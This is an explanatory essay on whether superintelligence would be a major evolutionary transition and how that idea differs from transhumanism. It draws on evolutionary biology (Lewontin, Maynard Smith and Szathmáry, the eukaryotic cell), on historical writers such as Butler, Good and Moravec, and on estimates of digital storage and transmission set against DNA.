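# Superintelligence as a Major Evolutionary Transition, and How It Differs from Transhumanism

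## Superintelligence, evolution and transhumanism: what is being compared

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial system that far outperforms people, and on some definitions large organizations, at nearly all cognitive work. Some biologists and AI researchers hold that its arrival would be a new stage in the evolution of life, comparable to the origin of the complex cell or of language. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, makes a version of this claim in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of *What Is Intelligence?*, where he classes AI as a major evolutionary transition. The term comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry and means a rare change in how life is organized, or in how it stores and passes on hereditary information, after which evolution works differently.

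The claim raises three questions: whether superintelligence would be a new stage of evolution, whether that is the same as transhumanism, and whether the timescales of biology and AI are comparable. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to extend their own abilities and lifespan, or their children's, well beyond present human limits. Transhumanists and forecasters of superintelligence both expect minds more capable than those of today's humans, which is probably why popular writing conflates the two ideas. But transhumanists would change existing people, whereas a superintelligence could arrive without any change to human brains. As for timescales, biologists measure evolution in generations and changes in organisms' traits, while AI researchers measure progress in test scores and computing power, and it is not obvious that any unit works for both.

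### What counts as superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines artificial superintelligence as a general AI with "superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are not superintelligent because each is superhuman in only one domain.

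A superintelligence in this sense would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine could ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues also allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

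The DeepMind definition is based on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of an agent's average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Superintelligence is a region towards the upper end of this continuous scale, with no sharp lower boundary. A major evolutionary transition is a change in organization or inheritance, so a machine could meet the DeepMind definition without amounting to a transition. Agüera y Arcas also separates the two ideas. He argues that the AI transition is already under way, that thresholds such as AGI and superintelligence are irrelevant to it, and that humanity is "already collectively superintelligent", since most of what individuals seem to achieve depends on the knowledge of others. Evidence that AI has become very capable therefore does not settle whether it is a major transition.

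That evidence is now considerable. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859, which he had found together with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Genewein and colleagues list other feats, including translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafting repairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on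 the hardest problems of the mathematics test FrontierMath, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. It does less well at operating a computer the way an office worker does, scoring 72.6% on the test OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI. Opinions differ on whether this adds up to AGI. Latent Space quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that AGI is here, while Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough. Alpöge and Claude outdid a whole field on the Riemann hypothesis, but the DeepMind definition requires that kind of superiority on virtually everything, and no system has it.

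### Natural selection and its three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) set out the logical core of Darwin's theory of natural selection in three principles. Members of a population differ from one another (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change over the generations.

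A finch population in the Galápagos shows them at work. The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant began studying the medium ground finches of the island of Daphne Major in 1973. The birds' beaks vary in size, and the Open University explains that adults with large beaks pass the trait on to their offspring. In 1977 a severe drought reduced the supply of seeds. *Every inch a finch* (Bell, 2015) explains that the small, soft seeds soon run out in such years, and selection then favors birds with beaks stout enough to crack the large, hard seeds that remain. More than 1,000 of the island's 1,200 medium ground finches died, according to NOVA's *Darwin's Predictions*. The larger birds survived better, and when the survivors bred in 1978, their offspring had beaks 4 percent larger, on average, than the previous generation.

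Lewontin's conditions are a good guide to where the theory applies, but meeting them does not guarantee evolutionary change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* article describes a gap that the philosopher Samir Okasha found. Suppose some large-beaked finches had many chicks that did not take after them, while others had only a few chicks that did. Large-beaked finches would still have more chicks on average, and chicks would still tend to resemble their parents, yet the next generation need not have larger beaks. Okasha therefore requires that the parents with the most offspring also be the ones whose offspring carry the trait. This requirement is a technicality for finches, but it matters more for anything whose "offspring" can differ greatly from the original.

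The three conditions do not require genes or living matter. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes, other material in the cell, or culture. The conditions do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under natural selection if one divides faster than the other.

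The clearest example in Lewontin's paper involves no organisms. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the four chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added one RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the mutants copied faster than the original. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes; without the substance, both doubled every minute. With the substance present, one original molecule would double ten times in 41 minutes, leaving about 1,000 copies, while one mutant would double about twenty times, leaving more than a million, as long as the ingredients lasted.

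So silicon is no obstacle in principle. Whether AI systems in fact evolve by natural selection depends on whether they vary, inherit traits, and reproduce at different rates because of those traits. These conditions are so general that they are easy to meet. Fast-copying molecules in a test tube meet all three, but they are not a landmark in the history of life.

### Butler, Good and Moravec

The idea that machines might continue evolution is almost as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Butler proposed that machines were a new kingdom of nature, following animals as animals had followed plants, and that people were "creating our own successors". He argued that usefulness to people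 did for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. He recognized a weakness in the analogy, which was that machines could not reproduce by themselves and would depend on people to continue their species until they developed reproductive organs. Butler thought people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

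Two years later, Butler took a different view in a second letter to the same newspaper, which Taylor and Dorin discuss in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. He described machines as extensions of the human body that increase people's physical and mental powers. This view is much closer to transhumanism than to a succession of species. Butler continued to explore the relation between people and machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

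Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, imagined a learning robot that, unlike Butler's machines, could reproduce. It would build others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best at finding fuel would stay active longest, and natural selection would operate through "purely mechanical agencies". Marshall's description meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, about a century before Lewontin stated them.

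In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This is a lower bar than the DeepMind definition because it compares the machine with individuals and not with organizations. Good argued that since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument does not require a population, inheritance or a struggle for survival, because the improvements come from design. It does assume that each round of improvement is not too much harder than the last, which the definition alone does not guarantee. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build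 such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

The roboticist Hans Moravec joined the two lines of thought. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) noted that humans already inherit in two ways, through genes and through a growing body of cultural information in brains, libraries and computers. Culture had so far depended on human bodies. He argued that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without people, and human DNA would be "out of a job". Moravec called this a genetic takeover, a phrase from a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith. According to the web essay *Memetic Takeover*, Cairns-Smith argued that life on Earth had already been through several such takeovers. Moravec expected the postbiological world to differ from the living one as much as life differs from lifeless chemistry. Moravec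 (1998) later summarized his forecast as humanlike performance from a ten-thousand-dollar personal computer in forty years, which means about 2028.

Moravec comes closest of these writers to the modern claim about major transitions, because the takeover he describes changes what carries hereditary information from one generation to the next. Good's intelligence explosion could happen without that change if people kept control of which machines were built and copied.

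### Two senses of "stage of evolution"

When people call AI a new stage of evolution, they may mean that natural selection produced AI, as it produced the finch's beak. Or they may mean that AI is a step in a longer history in which life has become more complex or more intelligent. The second claim could be true whether or not natural selection produced AI.

Either can be true without the other. The finches of Daphne Major evolved by natural selection in the full sense, but the change did not last. After another drought in 2003, birds with smaller beaks did better, partly because a larger species of finch had settled the island and competed for the big seeds. NOVA reports that beaks had shrunk by 5 percent by 2005, which roughly reversed the change of 1978. Steam power is the opposite case. Agüera y Arcas places the Industrial Revolution in the same history as the early transitions. He likens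 the partnership of people and heat engines to the one between early cells and the ancestors of mitochondria, the structures that supply complex cells with energy. Engineers designed the engines, and the comparison, whether or not one accepts it, does not depend on engines reproducing.

In a looser sense, AI is also necessarily a product of evolution, because evolution produced the people who build it. The same is true of a pocket watch, so nothing specific to AI follows from this.

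Much of the confusion comes from switching between the two senses without noticing. Butler was sure that no philosophical mind could doubt that machines would become supreme, and Taylor and Dorin find the same confidence in S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929), in which machines inevitably take over as the next stage of evolution. Natural selection doesn't support this confidence, because it favors whatever reproduces better in present conditions, and its direction can change when they do, as it did on Daphne Major when the available seeds changed. Conversely, even if AI systems turn out not to evolve by natural selection, because people design them and decide which ones to copy, AI might still be as large a step in the history of life as language was.

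The two claims need different evidence. To show that AI is a product of natural selection, we would have to find a population of AI systems that meets Lewontin's conditions. To show that AI is a step in a longer history, we need a rule that includes some changes in that history and excludes others. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight transitions in 1995. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, then cities, then steam and electricity, and then AI.

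## What makes an evolutionary transition major

### The eight transitions of 1995

Evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect life to become more complex over time, and most bacteria have stayed about as simple as their distant ancestors. Some lineages did become more complex, including those that led to oak trees and elephants. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, suggested that they did so through a series of major transitions, which changed how living things store and transmit information. The two biologists developed the theory in a book of the same year, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which lists eight:

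1. Replicating molecules came together in compartments, the forerunners of cells.
2. Genes that had copied themselves separately became linked in chromosomes.
3. DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information, and proteins replaced it as the main catalyst of chemical reactions, with a genetic code to translate between the two.
4. Simple cells without a nucleus (prokaryotes, such as bacteria) gave rise to complex cells with one (eukaryotes).
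5. Populations of asexual clones gave rise to sexual populations.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals gave rise to colonies with castes that do not reproduce, such as those of ants and termites.
8. Primate societies gave rise to human societies with language.

In many major transitions, units that had reproduced on their own could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The single-celled ancestors of animals each left their own descendants, whereas a skin cell can contribute to the next generation only by helping to keep the body alive. The parts also tend to divide the labor, as when an ant queen lays eggs and the workers gather food. The third recurring feature is a new way of storing or transmitting information. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, stresses that nobody claimed every transition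 has all of these features, or that each feature is equally important in every transition.

Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, points out that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry deliberately left vision, flight, warm-bloodedness and the move onto land off their list. These were important events that gave organisms new abilities, but they did not create a new level of organization or a new form of inheritance.

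### A worked example: the eukaryotic cell

The origin of the eukaryotic cell is on every common version of the list and has all three features. It began about two billion years ago, when one simpler cell came to live inside another. The host was an archaeon, a microbe that looks much like a bacterium but has a separate ancestry. Its closest known relatives are the Asgard archaea, which biologists discovered only about ten years ago, according to the review *Asgard archaea*. The cell inside it was an alphaproteobacterium, a type of bacterium, whose descendants are the mitochondria.

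Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, traced the core genes of eukaryotes to their sources and found that most of the cell's basic systems came mainly from the Asgard partner. The identifiable contribution of the other partner, an alphaproteobacterium, was small and mostly related to energy.

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost nearly all of its genes. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* infers that mitochondrial DNA still coded for at least 69 proteins in the last common ancestor of today's eukaryotes. In humans it codes for only 13, according to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*. The other genes either disappeared or moved to the nucleus. When a gene moves to the nucleus, the cell makes its protein outside the mitochondrion, where it is of no use. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* describes a transport system,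 probably built by the host, that brought these proteins back in. Once this system worked, the mitochondrion could do without its own copies of the genes, and it could not return to independent life.

The host's loss is less obvious. It kept its genes but came to rely on the bacterium for energy. As Tobiasson and colleagues note, researchers have found no eukaryote whose ancestors never had mitochondria. But many eukaryotes have since lost their mitochondria, so the host's dependence is less absolute than the bacterium's.

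The partners' reproduction also had to be coordinated. A free-living bacterium divides when conditions suit it, but mitochondrial division probably became part of the cell's own cycle during the merger, according to *Recent advances in understanding mitochondrial genome diversity*. The amoeba *Paulinella*, which took in a photosynthetic bacterium much more recently, shows how a host can gain such control. *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control* reports that the bacterium has lost key genes for copying its DNA and that the remaining versions are in the amoeba's nucleus, so the bacterium can no longer multiply without its host.

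The partners' interests could still diverge. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and a cell contains many of them. A mutant that copied itself faster would become more common within the cell even if it produced less energy and so harmed the cell. The transfer of genes to the nucleus reduces this danger because it leaves fewer genes in the mitochondria to mutate. Inheritance from one parent, usually the mother, probably helps too. If both parents passed on their mitochondria, two different lines would compete inside each of their offspring. With one parent, the mitochondria start out nearly identical, so selection among them has little variation to act on. *Modes and mechanisms for the inheritance of mitochondria and plastids* presents this as a hypothesis about why single-parent inheritance evolved. Fathers occasionally pass on mitochondria too, even in animals.

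A typical eukaryotic cell has about 1,000 times the volume of a typical bacterium, and all animals, plants and fungi consist of eukaryotic cells (Koonin, 2016, *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*). Szathmáry describes an emerging consensus that energy explains the difference. Mitochondria supplied more energy per gene, so cells had enough energy to experiment with more genes. The nucleus separated the reading of genes from the making of proteins, which allowed more elaborate control over which genes are active.

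Researchers still dispute how much of this the merger explains. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* finds that many of the gene duplications behind typical eukaryotic features occurred in the host's lineage before the mitochondrion arrived. This is evidence against the idea that mitochondria were needed to start the process, but it is compatible with a weaker claim, which Szathmáry treats separately, that the largest and most complex genomes came later and needed the extra energy.

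### Relatives, strangers and the control of conflict

In a 1997 review of the 1995 book, the biologist David Queller divided the transitions into fraternal and egalitarian ones. Fraternal transitions join relatives, such as the cells of a body or the ants of a colony. The members are similar to begin with, so the first benefit usually comes from numbers. Division of labor follows, and can go so far that most members never reproduce. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners with different abilities, such as the archaeon and the bacterium. Both partners must keep reproducing, because neither can produce the other. A lichen, for example, is a partnership of a fungus and an alga, and the fungus cannot produce algae.

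Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, explains how natural selection can favor a worker ant that has no offspring. Suppose an animal that helps its parents adds *b* siblings to the family but gives up *c* offspring of its own. If its genetic relatedness to the siblings is *r* and to its own offspring *s*, selection favors helping when *br* > *cs*. The cells of a young body are clones, so *r* and *s* are both 1. In a family whose parents mate only with each other, both are on average ½. In either case the relatednesses cancel out, and selection favors helping when *b* is greater than *c*. If the mother takes a new mate, the helper is raising half-siblings, so *r* falls to ¼ and *b* must be more than twice *c*.

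The record fits this logic well. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) report in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* that permanently multicellular life has evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division, which makes the group a clone. Slime molds, which form their multicellular stage by gathering cells from the surroundings, have never progressed beyond part-time multicellularity. Hamilton's rule cannot explain cooperation between an archaeon and a bacterium, because they are not relatives. In that case, the partners' shared fate matters, because a bacterium that passes from a host cell to its daughter cells leaves more descendants if the host does well.

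A new whole is at risk as long as its parts can still gain by reproducing at its expense. Koonin recounts another of Spiegelman's test-tube experiments that shows this. The experimenters let an enzyme copy a virus's RNA for a limited time, then repeatedly moved some of the product to a fresh tube for another round of copying. They ended up with a much shorter molecule that had lost every gene for making proteins and kept little more than the signals the enzyme needs to copy it. Selection among the molecules had favored fast copying at the expense of everything that made them a virus. Similarly, in cancer, selection among the body's cells favors those that divide fastest until the body dies.

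Chromosomes probably helped early cells limit competition among their genes. When genes are separate, one that copies itself faster can crowd out others, including some the cell needs. Genes linked in a chromosome are copied together, so each can do well only if the cell does. Some bee, ant and wasp colonies limit competition among their members through worker policing, in which workers prevent one another from reproducing.

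West and colleagues set two conditions for what biologists call a transition in individuality. Group members must be unable to reproduce outside the group, and conflict within it must be negligible. Honeybees meet both conditions. Social aphids have little conflict, but a queen can still breed if her soldiers are removed, so they fail the first. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies but have too much conflict to meet the second. West and colleagues judge that humans fail both.

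Not everyone thinks that resolving conflict drives transitions. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma holds that transitions start only in groups that had no conflict to resolve, such as clones and the families of strictly monogamous parents. Bourke (2023) discusses this view in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* and agrees with it about the origin of multicellular bodies. But he replies that the cells that formed those bodies had already controlled their own internal conflicts, that larger bodies later had to contain cancer, and that the first insect colonies probably did have conflict, for example over which female would replace the queen. The disagreement is mostly about timing and insects. Neither side thinks that a group can become a stable individual while its members are working against one another.

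### From eight transitions to seven, and to fewer still

Szathmáry reduced the list to seven in 2015. He made the origin of chromosomes part of the origin of the first cells, and sex part of the origin of the eukaryotic cell. He argued that sex had never fitted well because a mating pair does not become a building block of anything larger or produce new mating pairs. He also added the origin of plastids, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae, which began as bacteria inside a eukaryotic cell.

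The revision also introduced limited transitions, such as the one in *Paulinella*, which have the usual features but have not led to a great diversification of life. Szathmáry thinks biologists could recognize that a population is heading for a transition if units that used to reproduce separately are joining, benefit from doing so, and have something new in how they inherit. But he thinks nobody can predict whether the transition will be major or limited. If he is right, nobody could yet know that a transition involving AI was major in this sense, even if one had already begun.

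Other biologists narrowed the definition. Herron proposes counting all and only the events that produce a new population of evolutionary individuals. An evolutionary individual is an entity that natural selection acts on as a unit, such as a eukaryotic cell or an animal. This definition removes some of the 1995 transitions and adds others that few people had considered, including the origin of colonial animals such as the Portuguese man o' war, whose body is made of many joined animals with different tasks.

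| Origin of | 1995 list | Szathmáry, 2015 | Herron, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chromosomes | Yes | Part of first cells | Yes |
| Genetic code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eukaryotic cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Part of eukaryotic cell | No, in most cases |
| Plastids | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multicellular organisms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colonies with sterile castes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
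| Colonial animals | No | No | Yes |
| Human language | Yes | Yes | No |

### The dispute over language

The narrower definition is a response to an old complaint that the events on the list have little in common. Queller thought that the 1995 book was really two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson later argued that the list has no theoretical unity. This matters because biologists want to generalize from one transition to the next, and if the events are too different, what they learn about the origin of animals may be no help in understanding the origin of language.

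Language is the clearest problem case. It gave people a powerful new way to transmit information, but it did not merge them into a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. People who speak the same language still have their own children and differing reproductive interests. Herron therefore removes language from the list. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) also give language as their example of an item that fails the test of individuality.

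Herron argues that importance is a poor criterion for a major transition, so the importance of language is not enough reason to include it. Biologists could measure importance by the number of new species, the effect on the atmosphere or in many other ways, and they would probably never agree. The criterion also rules out recent changes, because their consequences are still unknown. Herron would rather define transitions by what happens in them and then study which ones have large effects.

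The philosopher Samir Okasha also favors the narrow definition in a review article, *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective* (2022). He thinks it has the best chance of picking out events that are objectively alike, and so of supporting a general theory. It also avoids having to define a change in "the way in which genetic information is transmitted", a notion he finds murky. The broad definition doesn't specify how different a new method has to be, and the same difficulty will arise for any claim about computers.

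Szathmáry nevertheless defends the double definition as "a feature rather than a bug". He argues that anything that evolves by natural selection must multiply and inherit, so a theory of how evolution itself has changed should cover both. The two are also connected in practice. In a body, liver cells must produce liver cells and skin cells must produce skin cells, although both have the same DNA. Multicellular life therefore depended on a second inheritance system that passes on which genes are active. Szathmáry even counts the genetic code as a union of formerly separate units. In his account, cells with partly different codes combined, and afterwards neither code could be passed on without the other.

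Szathmáry's case for language as a major transition begins with how much it can transmit. Some systems of inheritance can pass on only a few types, while others allow so many that a population could never try them all. A stretch of DNA just 100 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about a 1 followed by 60 zeros. Language is similarly open-ended, because people can keep combining words into new sentences. Szathmáry argues that this made cumulative culture possible and let unrelated people negotiate who would do what, which no other animal can do. *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, which looks for comparable turning points in the history of minds, emphasizes a related point in the original theory, that a change in the basis of inheritance affects what later generations can evolve.

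But Szathmáry concedes much of the critics' point. He accepts that human groups are too short-lived for a transition "in a purely biological sense" and relies on culture instead. Some researchers go further and argue that human societies have become, or are becoming, higher-order individuals. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of papers that variously place this change among early human bands, in the first farming communities, or in a future symbiosis of people and AI. In the last paper, McShea doubts that any such transition has happened or will happen soon. Carmel and colleagues, who include Szathmáry, call the field "still largely speculative". They keep the broad definition but acknowledge that new individuals and new systems of inheritance do not always arise together.

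The critics seem right that the original list contains two kinds of event, changes in inheritance and the emergence of new kinds of individual. Changes in inheritance can still be important when they don't produce new kinds of individual. Someone who calls AI a major transition could mean either kind of change, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### Inheritance, individuality and selection

The claim about AI is easier to assess if we divide it into three tests:

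- Inheritance: is there a new way to store information and pass it on, one that changes what can evolve afterwards?
- Individuality: have units that once reproduced separately become parts of a whole that reproduces as one, with little conflict among them?
- Selection: is there a population that meets Lewontin's three conditions? The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this a Darwinian population.

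The tests overlap. A whole is an evolutionary individual only if selection acts on it, so anything that fully passes the test of individuality also passes the test of selection. But something can pass the test of selection without passing the test of individuality, as Spiegelman's RNA molecules did when they evolved by natural selection without merging into a larger whole. Herron emphasizes that individuality and selection also come in degrees, so a candidate can pass in part.

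The eukaryotic cell passes all three tests. Its genome combines genes from formerly separate organisms, its parts reproduce together, and eukaryotic cells have been under natural selection ever since. Language passes the inheritance test but fails the individuality test. Whether it passes the selection test depends on what is supposed to be evolving. Traditions vary, people learn them from one another, and groups with successful traditions may grow or be imitated, so there is a reasonable case that culture evolves by a form of selection. But people also pick up traditions from outside their group, much as bacteria pick up genes from other bacteria, and human groups do not produce daughter groups as regularly as animals produce offspring.

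## Digital information as a new system of inheritance

Digital technology is more likely to pass the inheritance test than the other two. In *Information in the Biosphere*, Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) argue in detail that it does pass. They treat the history of life as a series of changes in what carries information, from RNA to DNA, then to learned behavior and language, and next to binary code. They think this latest transition has already begun, and that living things, machines and human society are fusing as it proceeds.

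### What digital code shares with DNA

Digital copying can be far more accurate than copying RNA or DNA. By Gillings and colleagues' figures, copying RNA introduces about one error in every 10,000 to one million letters, and copying DNA about one in every 100 million to 10 billion. Digital copying can introduce as few as one error in 10¹⁷. Engineers can also choose the level of accuracy. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that suitable coding can make errors on a noisy channel as rare as desired, provided the transmission rate stays below the channel's capacity.

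Selection needs variation, which very accurate copying limits. But Gillings and colleagues argue that digital information gets its variety mostly from recombination. Sex mixes the genes of two members of a species, whereas a program can in principle combine any files it can access. The amount of digital information available to combine is also large. The largest known animal genome, at 129 billion base pairs, would take up about 32 gigabytes, or roughly half the storage of an ordinary smartphone in 2015.

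Genes affect the world only when cells express them, for example by making the proteins they code for. Gillings and colleagues see AI as the digital equivalent of gene expression. Their examples include algorithms that choose what web users see, set prices, and assign work to the engineers of Hong Kong's subway. The most important difference between digital code and earlier records, such as books, seems to be that code can take effect as soon as a machine runs it, without a person having to read it.

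The analogy is weaker for selection. Digital items do reproduce at different rates, since downloading a video makes it more common and most tweets are never copied. But Gillings and colleagues concede that the process is more Lamarckian than Darwinian, because most changes are deliberate improvements that later copies inherit. Wikipedia's editors had made more than 750 million edits by the time of their article, and few of them were random.

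### When digital storage would match DNA

Gillings and colleagues also compare the amount of digital information with the amount of DNA in the biosphere. They estimate that the world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes (5 zettabytes) of digital information in 2014, after three decades in which the amount had doubled about every 2.5 years. For DNA, they use the estimate in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) of about 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs in all living cells. Each base pair has four possible values, so one byte can hold four base pairs, and the total is about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes.

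DNA therefore held about 2.6 million billion times as much information as digital storage did. This seems to conflict with the article's abstract, which describes the two as being of "a similar magnitude". The abstract would be more accurate if it meant one genome per person, which comes to about 10¹⁹ bytes for all of humanity. Digital storage was about 500 times that.

If digital storage starts at *S* bytes and grows by a fraction *g* each year, it reaches a total of *D* bytes after

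ln(*D*/*S*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

Gillings and colleagues give a growth rate of 30 to 38 percent a year and conclude that parity is about 110 years away. Closing the gap requires 51 doublings, which would take about 110 years at 38 percent, about 135 years at 30 percent, and 128 years at their own doubling time of 2.5 years. The article also mentions a potential total of 10²⁴ bytes, based on plans for very large storage facilities. Starting from that number would shorten the time to parity to between 94 and 115 years.

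The estimate of DNA has a margin of error of about two thirds in either direction, but because growth is exponential, an error that large moves the date by less than five years. The growth rate affects the date much more, and it seems to have fallen.

If storage had kept growing at 30 to 38 percent a year, the 5 zettabytes of 2014 would have become 24 to 35 by 2020. The market research firm IDC counted only 6.7. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* forecast growth of 19.2 percent a year up to 2025. The 2014 and 2020 estimates probably don't count exactly the same things, since together they imply growth of only 5 percent a year. IDC's own series is a better guide to the recent trend, and StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020) quotes an IDC researcher as saying that stored data was doubling about every four years. At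 IDC's rate, parity is about two centuries away.

| Digital storage at the start | Growth per year | Years to parity | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014 | 38% | 110 | 2124 |
| 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014 | 30% | 135 | 2149 |
| 6.7 × 10²¹ bytes in 2020 | 19.2% | 200 | 2220 |

The AI boom does not seem to have restored the old rate. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) describes "uncertainty and restraint" in the expansion of storage capacity, even though people and machines are generating data ever faster. Spending on one large category of business storage rose by a third in the year to mid-2026, but IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* (2026) attributes this overwhelmingly to higher prices.

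It is also unclear what parity would show. The DNA figure counts the copies in every cell, so a single human body contributes the same genome trillions of times. The digital figure likewise counts the same film once for every disk that holds it. Neither figure measures how much distinct information exists or how much of it has any function.

No earlier transition depended on the amount of information. Szathmáry counts language as a major transition, although the first speakers certainly didn't have more information in their heads than there was in the biosphere's DNA. Language mattered because it let people pass on things that genes could not. *Broadening Ontologization Design* (2025), which treats digitalization as the latest information transition, quotes Maynard Smith and Szathmáry as saying that evolution depends on changes in the information "passed between generations". A warehouse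 of backup disks could bring the amount of digital information closer to the amount in the biosphere's DNA without changing what one generation passes to the next.

### Transmission in the biosphere and on the internet

Storage is only half of the comparison, because inherited information also has to get from one place to another. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) estimates how many bits per second living things and human technology send. For the biosphere it multiplies four numbers:

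- about 7 × 10²⁹ bacteria and other cells without a nucleus, living in the dense mats called biofilms
- six neighbors with which each cell can exchange chemical signals
- 0.4 percent of cells signaling at any given moment
- 10⁻⁴ bits per second for each pair, or about one bit every three hours

The biosphere transmits an estimated 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits per second. The same method gives about 3 × 10¹¹ bits per second for all human conversation. Internet traffic was about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second in 2017 and growing by 26 percent a year. At that rate, it was still about a billion times lower than the biosphere's in 2022. If that growth continued, the internet would overtake the biosphere around 2113.

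The paper calls this an order-of-magnitude estimate, and two of its four biological inputs are poorly known. A tenfold error in any of the four would move the date by about ten years. The paper calls it intriguing that transmission and storage both give a crossover about a century away. But little can be inferred from this coincidence, because the gaps differ by a factor of about a million and happen to take similar times to close at the growth rates chosen. Using IDC's growth rate for storage puts the two dates a century apart.

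The 2023 estimate also uses "transmission" differently from the theory of major transitions, where it means passing hereditary information to the next generation. The biological figure includes chemical messages between neighboring cells but not the copying of DNA. The technological figure covers all internet traffic, most of which nobody keeps. According to IDC, people and machines created or copied 64.2 zettabytes of data in 2020, and less than 2 percent of it survived into 2021.

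### Agüera y Arcas and Turchin on symbiosis

Agüera y Arcas bases his argument more on mutual dependence than on the amount of information. In the Antikythera chapter, he describes AI as a symbiosis of people and electronics that creates "more powerful predictors", and says it shares the basic properties of earlier transitions. Computers had long stored information and followed fixed instructions, but until the 2020s all complex modeling of the world took place in brains. He expects artificial predictors to outnumber people soon and to run much faster than nervous systems.

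He supports his claim of dependence with a thought experiment about an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion in space that would destroy most electronics below it. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with food, would not notice. The United States of 1924 would have coped too, since only half of its households had electricity. Today the pulse would stop water pumps, farms, refineries and transport, and he expects mass death would soon follow. In his view, people in modern cities cannot survive on their own, just as a cell cannot survive outside the body.

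This is also why he thinks no threshold of superintelligence matters. He compares the first large language models to ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945. Computers improved enormously after ENIAC, but he sees those improvements, and AI's since it became general, as changes of degree. If the transition consists of people and machines coming to depend on each other, it can happen before machines outperform people at everything.

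Agüera y Arcas credits the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin with a very similar idea from the 1970s, the metasystem transition. *The Metasystem Transition*, by Turchin and Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, defines it as a change in which several copies of a system, possibly with variations, become parts of a new system that also has a mechanism for controlling them. Single cells became animals in this way. Turchin described the path to human society as a series of levels, each controlling the one below: movement is the control of position, a simple reflex is the control of movement, and so on up to thought and then culture, which is the control of thought.

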